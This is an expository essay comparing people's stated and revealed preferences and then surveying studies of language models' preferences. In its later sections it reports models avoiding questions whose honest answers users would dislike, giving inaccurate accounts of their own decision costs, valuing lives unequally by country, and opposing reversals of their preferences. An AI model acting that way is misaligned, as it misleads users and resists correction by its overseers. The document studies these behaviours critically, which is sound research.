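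The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on algorithms to learn what is in our own minds. Brown replies that House and Hao's feeds led them to ask a question, which they answered by thinking about themselves rather than simply accepting what the feeds suggested.

The feed influenced House by raising the question, but it is harder to know whether it also strengthened or created her interest. If the series appeared only after she had watched several like them, the program was mostly responding to her own choices. A company could measure influence across many people by no longer recommending such series to a random half of its users and checking whether fewer of them came to call themselves bisexual than in the other half. Without such evidence, the safest account is that the program matched House with other viewers and she inferred the desire herself.

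Larry would learn nothing new from a feed like House's. He already knows that he is attracted to men, and the feed would not account for his wish to lose the attraction.

### Comparing a feed with what users say they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed participants all of these in random order and asked, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

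Overall, readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its choices of political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (by 0.24).

Both differences in the ratings are small, and the first favours the algorithm, so the study doesn't show that feeds mostly give people what they don't want. But Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. If more time meant people were getting more of what they wanted, they should not have given lower ratings to the political tweets the algorithm chose.

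Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore reinforce a bias they hold deliberately. The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so a site with millions of tweets might get a different result.

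The participants were also judging tweets, not their own desires. Someone who doesn't want angry tweets may just find them unpleasant and have no wish to change how he reacts to them.

### Limits on screen time

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied whether people use social media more than they want to. Their 2020 experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) reports 1,933 participants and two treatments. One let participants set a daily time limit for each app, which they usually couldn't override immediately. The other paid them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period.

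In the main results Brown quotes, 78 per cent of participants set limits that restricted them and kept using them into the final weeks, although they were not paid to do so. The limits reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Using a mathematical model of habit and self-control, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

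Far more people accepted these limits than opened the smokers' savings accounts, but setting a limit put no money at risk. Like other requests for fewer options, a limit is evidence that someone expects to act later against what they prefer now.

People who had been paid to use social media less also kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using it is habit-forming. This is a problem for a program that treats viewing time as a sign of what people want. If today's recommendations make Larry more likely to watch tomorrow, his longer viewing time is partly an effect of those recommendations.

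Brown treats the experiment as evidence that people fail to follow their second-order desires, and he compares heavy users to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But someone can set a limit because he needs to sleep, without objecting to his enjoyment of videos. The 31 per cent is an estimate of how much use comes from self-control problems. It doesn't measure how much of that use comes from desires that people wish they didn't have.

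### When choices predict better than words

Behaviour is ambiguous, but Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that what people write can be a worse guide to what they want than what they choose. Their 267 participants first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, for example between a certain prize and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's choices or their instructions, and it predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs.

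| What the model received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from more revealing pairs, which either had no obvious best option or were designed to detect well-known inconsistencies in how people treat risk. For example, many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. These preferences are inconsistent because the second comparison only divides both probabilities by four.

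The instructions seem to have done worse because people found it hard to describe their own tastes. The AI-written descriptions, which were much longer, did almost as well as the choices. Among people for whom the method made a difference, 56 per cent picked the one that suited them better, which is not clearly better than chance. The main results were similar when the researchers used GPT-5.4.

This is good evidence against assuming that people's words always reveal more than their choices. But the advantage was only three percentage points, and the experiment tested first-order preferences about gambles. The model's prediction counted as correct if it matched what the person later chose, even if the person would regret that choice.

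Suppose a gambler takes the riskier lottery every time but hates his taste for risk, and tells the agent never to gamble on his behalf. A model that learns from his choices could predict all 13 of his new choices correctly. An agent that followed his instructions would get all 13 wrong, so this measure gives lower scores to agents that serve his second-order desire more faithfully. Ellis and Huang leave cases where words and choices diverge to future research, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

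### Asking better questions

Brown's first remedy is to give users more control. Sites could survey people about what they want from a feed, let them choose feeds run by other organisations, or let them tell a language model in their own words what to show them. He argues for these ideas but doesn't test them. In their review of ways to build human values into recommenders, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list as an open problem how to make controls that people actually use. The screen-time limits are an encouraging exception, though they control only how much people see.

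More control could also have a drawback. House probably would not have asked for sapphic music, so Spotify would not have played it to her if it had played only what she asked for. Brown therefore suggests that sites tell people which groups of users they have been matched with, and ask whether they want more of what those groups like.

Short questions tend to get answers that need interpreting. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. The descriptions averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as first thoughts rather than the result of deep reflection. Nearly half asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

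Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to draw out people's reasons through conversation. Their 21 participants judged whether a simulated character was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples and rubbish among other characters' orchards. A language model suggested what each person seemed to be basing these judgements on, proposed other considerations, and asked whether they mattered. Using the whole conversation, the model then predicted the person's judgements of new cases with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a version without this reflective step. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone would be harmed either way. Accuracy was 65 per cent with the reflective step and 53 per cent without it.

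These small studies used GPT-3.5, now an old model. In the second, a conventional program that learned from 30 of each person's own judgements reached 79 per cent, so the conversation may be most useful when there are few examples to learn from. The conversation also changed some people's minds about what respect is. Participants judged the test cases afterwards, so it may have helped create the standard the researchers used to assess it. Judging a process by whether people later endorse its results has the same weakness.

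In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to change what systems record about people, arguing that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. They think adding preferences about preferences doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which influences distort a person's choices. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how a person's values support one another.

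Their main example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in deciding. Some people who at first wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible against abortion turned out to care whether she could talk to trusted mentors or relate the choice to her own faith. Participants then judge which values would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

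This shows that people with different values can accept the procedure as fair, but not that the interviews found what each person really values or that the method can settle a conflict within one person. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical". A method that filters out slogans might also filter out sincere convictions. When Martin, the gay man who concluded that God asks him to be celibate, explains his decision, a designer has to decide whether he is expressing a value or repeating a doctrine, and designers with different religious views might well disagree.

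### What asking would yield from Larry

Suppose a site tells Larry that he often watches videos popular with LGBTQ+ people and asks whether he would like more. Brown suggests a question much like this one. If Larry's mother is looking over his shoulder, the question itself could expose him, and he would probably say no regardless of what he wanted.

The site could privately ask Larry whether he wishes such videos didn't interest him. An honest yes would reveal a second-order desire that his viewing time can't. The site could also ask whether he would feel the same if his parents approved, which would help show why he has the wish. His answers might differ after church and after a weekend with Ted, so it would be worth asking more than once.

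The site would still have to decide what to show Larry. It could subtract w points from the score of any kind of video he has asked not to see. In the earlier example, the wedding video is ahead by 0.19 points, so the cookery video would come first if w were above 0.19. But w represents how much weight his wish should have relative to what he watches, and he may never have thought about that. The site could let him choose w himself. The setting would be easy to change back a week later, unlike a programme that really removed the attraction.

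## Reading AI models' preferences from what they do

Researchers can also use behaviour to study the preferences of AI models. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is in some ways easier to observe than Larry. An experimenter can offer it the same choice hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation, without worrying that parents overhearing will affect the choice.

Suppose a model can choose between sorting a list of words and inventing metaphors. If it says it would rather invent metaphors, it has stated a preference. If it then has to do the task it picked, its choice reveals a preference in something like the economists' sense. If it says it wishes it liked sorting lists more, it is making a claim about which preferences to have, as someone with a second-order desire might.

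In all three cases the evidence is the model's output. A tendency to pick metaphors comes close to being a desire under the action theory, but under the pleasure theory a system with no feelings could have the same tendency without wanting anything.

### Choosing between described outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because their answers varied, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted this formula:

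P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so this is the noisy-choice model with bell-shaped noise. It fitted the choices of larger AI models better, and in the largest ones, preferences were circular, like the shopper's among tea, coffee and cocoa, in fewer than 1 in 100 sets of three outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues' most alarming result was about how models value human lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve U = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, one life there has the same utility as ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They found roughly this ratio in GPT-4o, with ten American lives equal to one Japanese life. The ratio depends heavily on a. If a were 0.5 for both countries, the same difference in b would make the ratio about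 100 to 1.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests whether forcing a model to choose creates the apparent preference. GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of countries when a four-point scale made it favour one country's people over another's, but it consistently valued the lives equally when a five-point scale offered a neutral midpoint.

Forcing a model to choose between two outcomes doesn't necessarily create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so if an indifferent model always answered "A", it would pick each outcome half the time and the two would get equal utilities. The ranking therefore reflects some real tendency to favour certain outcomes. But a doctor with one dose and two patients might favour the younger patient if she had to choose and still prefer to toss a coin, which an observer would miss if they never offered her that option.

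In a comment quoted in the online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika says the ratios come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. An observer then has to decide whether the quick answers or the considered ones show what the model values, which is much the same problem as deciding between Larry's impulses and his reflections.

### Choices a model has to carry out

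In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made each model do the tasks it chose. In three experiments, they tested twenty models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the first experiment, each model chose between two versions of one task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. In the second, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from the website Quora. In the third, they chose between pieces of professional work from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the answers in the third experiment after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

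For the second and third experiments, Wang and colleagues fitted the noisy-choice formula with an extra term for models that favour an option because of its position. They report the results on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A 600-point gap means that a model picks the higher-rated option 97 per cent of the time.

Most models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Among the Quora questions, they favoured explaining concepts and solving technical problems over recommending products and making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would dislike. Such questions were rated 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones with a more welcome answer, so a model choosing between the two would pick the unwelcome one only about 14 per cent of the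 time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. That term may be too strong, since avoiding a question doesn't show that a model would flatter the asker if it had to answer.

Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones the researchers called "leisure". To make these questions, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to construct questions that would draw out similar writing. A language model labelled 336 of 400 free essays "contemplative", and their most common subjects were memory and attention. But the leisure questions were synthetic, while the others came from people on Quora. Since the models also favoured well-written questions, some of their apparent preference for leisure may be a preference for good writing.

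#### How far the models agreed

For types of question, the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79. For sectors of work, typical correlations were about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement or slight disagreement. The models generally ranked professional and technical work highest and real estate lowest. When they had free time and software tools, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

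Wang and colleagues call the preferences stable. Their main evidence is that more capable models' choices formed fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circles on the Quora questions. The correlation weakened to −0.60 when they left out models with a strong bias towards one position. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. A lack of circles also shows only that a model's choices are consistent with each other. A model could rank tasks consistently and still rank them differently when a user asks it to play an estate agent.

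#### Why they call the preferences emergent

Wang and colleagues call a preference "emergent" when training objectives don't easily explain it. Companies want models to do tedious work and reward them for it, so a preference for avoiding it seems commercially unhelpful. No obvious part of training explains a dislike of real estate either.

However, before its assistant training, a model learns from a great deal of human writing, in which people often complain about tedious work. It could pick up the pattern there. Testing this would require comparing each model with its version from before the assistant training, which Wang and colleagues couldn't access. So "emergent" here means that the cause is unknown, not that the models developed tastes independently of their training.

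### Whether stated preferences predict conduct

Some studies described as measuring revealed preferences don't require models to act. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a model deciding what to do about an imaginary runaway trolley faces no actual choice, so both sides of the comparison are statements.

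Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank seven models' preferences among outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

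The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written when the models were simply urged to do well won 77 per cent of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement.

One explanation is that the models didn't treat the prize as real. But when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the entries did worse than those written with no prize, winning only 40.5 per cent of the time. Imaginary consequences can therefore affect the work, although training to avoid harm might produce that effect whether or not a model treats the prize as real. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the stated rankings are not desires of the kind that motivate animals. Their result supports this for effort on writing tasks, but they didn't test the most advanced models. They also mention a study by Slama and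 colleagues in which models' preferences did predict what they advised about donations and which requests they refused.

#### Models' accounts of their own priorities

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' medical decisions with their descriptions of how they make them. For each patient, a model estimated the chance of illness and, separately, chose to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers worked out which penalties for missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals best explained the model's choices. They also asked the model what penalties it would use.

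Suppose a model that cannot defer says that missing an illness is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose illness whenever the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If its decisions instead fit a ratio of 3, its threshold is 25 per cent, so it would not diagnose illness in a patient with a 15 per cent chance of it, even though its stated ratio implies that it should.

This table gives the share of actual decisions that each set of costs predicted:

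| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for a specific case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

When GPT-5 reasoned minimally, its own account was right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three options. The comparison favors the fitted costs, though, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to predict. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. Llama's account for a specific case did almost as well as the fitted costs.

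The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues gave a model its own earlier estimate of the chance of illness, it became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Someone who saw only one version of the prompt would have mistaken the costs for a fixed feature of the model.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a gap between models' answers and their play in games. It uses preferences fitted to the answers to predict the last round of each game, when no later round can affect the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself won.

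### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how well an observer could predict an agent under very favourable conditions. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and the agent always does what it believes is best, so the observer doesn't have to separate the agent's planner from its reward function. The agent also knows what each action leads to in the setting where the observer has watched it. Only the agent's model of the world, its beliefs about how causes produce effects, is hidden from the observer.

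Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In a simplified version, imagine five equally common kinds of patient:

| Patients | Helped by A | Helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds with healthy blood pressure | 1 | 2 |
| 3 kinds with unhealthy blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| **All 5 kinds** | **2** | **3** |

The AI prefers B. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nothing changes for the first two kinds of patient, so B is still ahead by one there. But nobody has seen how the other three kinds respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. The AI may believe that B would help two of them and A none, so that B wins by 4 to 1, or that A would help all three and B none, so that A wins by 4 to 2. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the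 AI will choose.

The record still limits B's possible overall lead. Across the three unfamiliar kinds, B could be anywhere from three behind to three ahead. Adding its known lead of one gives an overall lead between −2 and 4 out of five. The observer can rule out A only if B's known lead is larger than the number of unfamiliar kinds. Suppose that four of the five kinds initially had healthy blood pressure, and that B helped all four and A only one. B's known lead would be three, with only one unfamiliar kind, so the AI would choose B whatever it believed about that kind.

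Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for changes that fix a variable at a known value. They also prove that if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however long the record. Watching the AI in more settings narrows the range of actions it might take. The range widens if the AI is pursuing something that only resembles what the observer measures. If the two are unrelated, the record gives no information about what the AI will do.

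These limits also apply to a preference for short lists. One model might pick them because its mistakes accumulate in long ones, and another because it avoids repetitive work. The two could behave identically in the original experiment, but if they had a tool that corrected mistakes, the first might start picking long lists while the second kept picking short ones.

### When words and choices disagree

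Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright, even though its forced choices favour some countries. Training can shape a model's choices and its descriptions of itself separately, so the model may differ from a person who believes in equality and is ashamed of a prejudice, though the two look a little alike.

Suppose a model learns from human writing to treat sorting lists as a chore, and its developers then reward it for saying that it is happy to help with anything. It may pick the shorter list and say that it doesn't mind long ones. It could do this without having any attitude towards its tendency to avoid long lists. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires wins, could show the same mismatch between words and choices if someone had taught him what to say. Agreement between words and choices is also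 ambiguous, because developers could have trained a model to describe its choices accurately.

Larry's upbringing also shaped both what he says and what he does. His attempts to change himself are better evidence of his second-order desire, and an observer would need similar evidence about a model.

Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference was reversed. They then measured how the model ranked these futures alongside ordinary outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their stronger preferences.

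These stated preferences are second-order in form because they are about other preferences. But a model that cared only about the outcomes would also have a reason to rank the reversal low, just as Jeffrey's smoker had a reason to keep his taste for smoking. An overall trend could also hide exceptions, such as a model in Mimi's position, which would have a strong preference and rank its reversal high. Finding such a model would require examining preferences one at a time.

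An experimenter could make the choice real by letting a model pick examples for its own further training, some that would strengthen its tendency to choose short lists and some that would weaken it. The experimenter would then have to carry out the training and, as with Larry's programme, check whether the model would accept the opposite training just as readily. If the model consistently chose to weaken the tendency, it would be doing what an agent with a second-order desire might do, but earlier training could also have taught it to make that choice.
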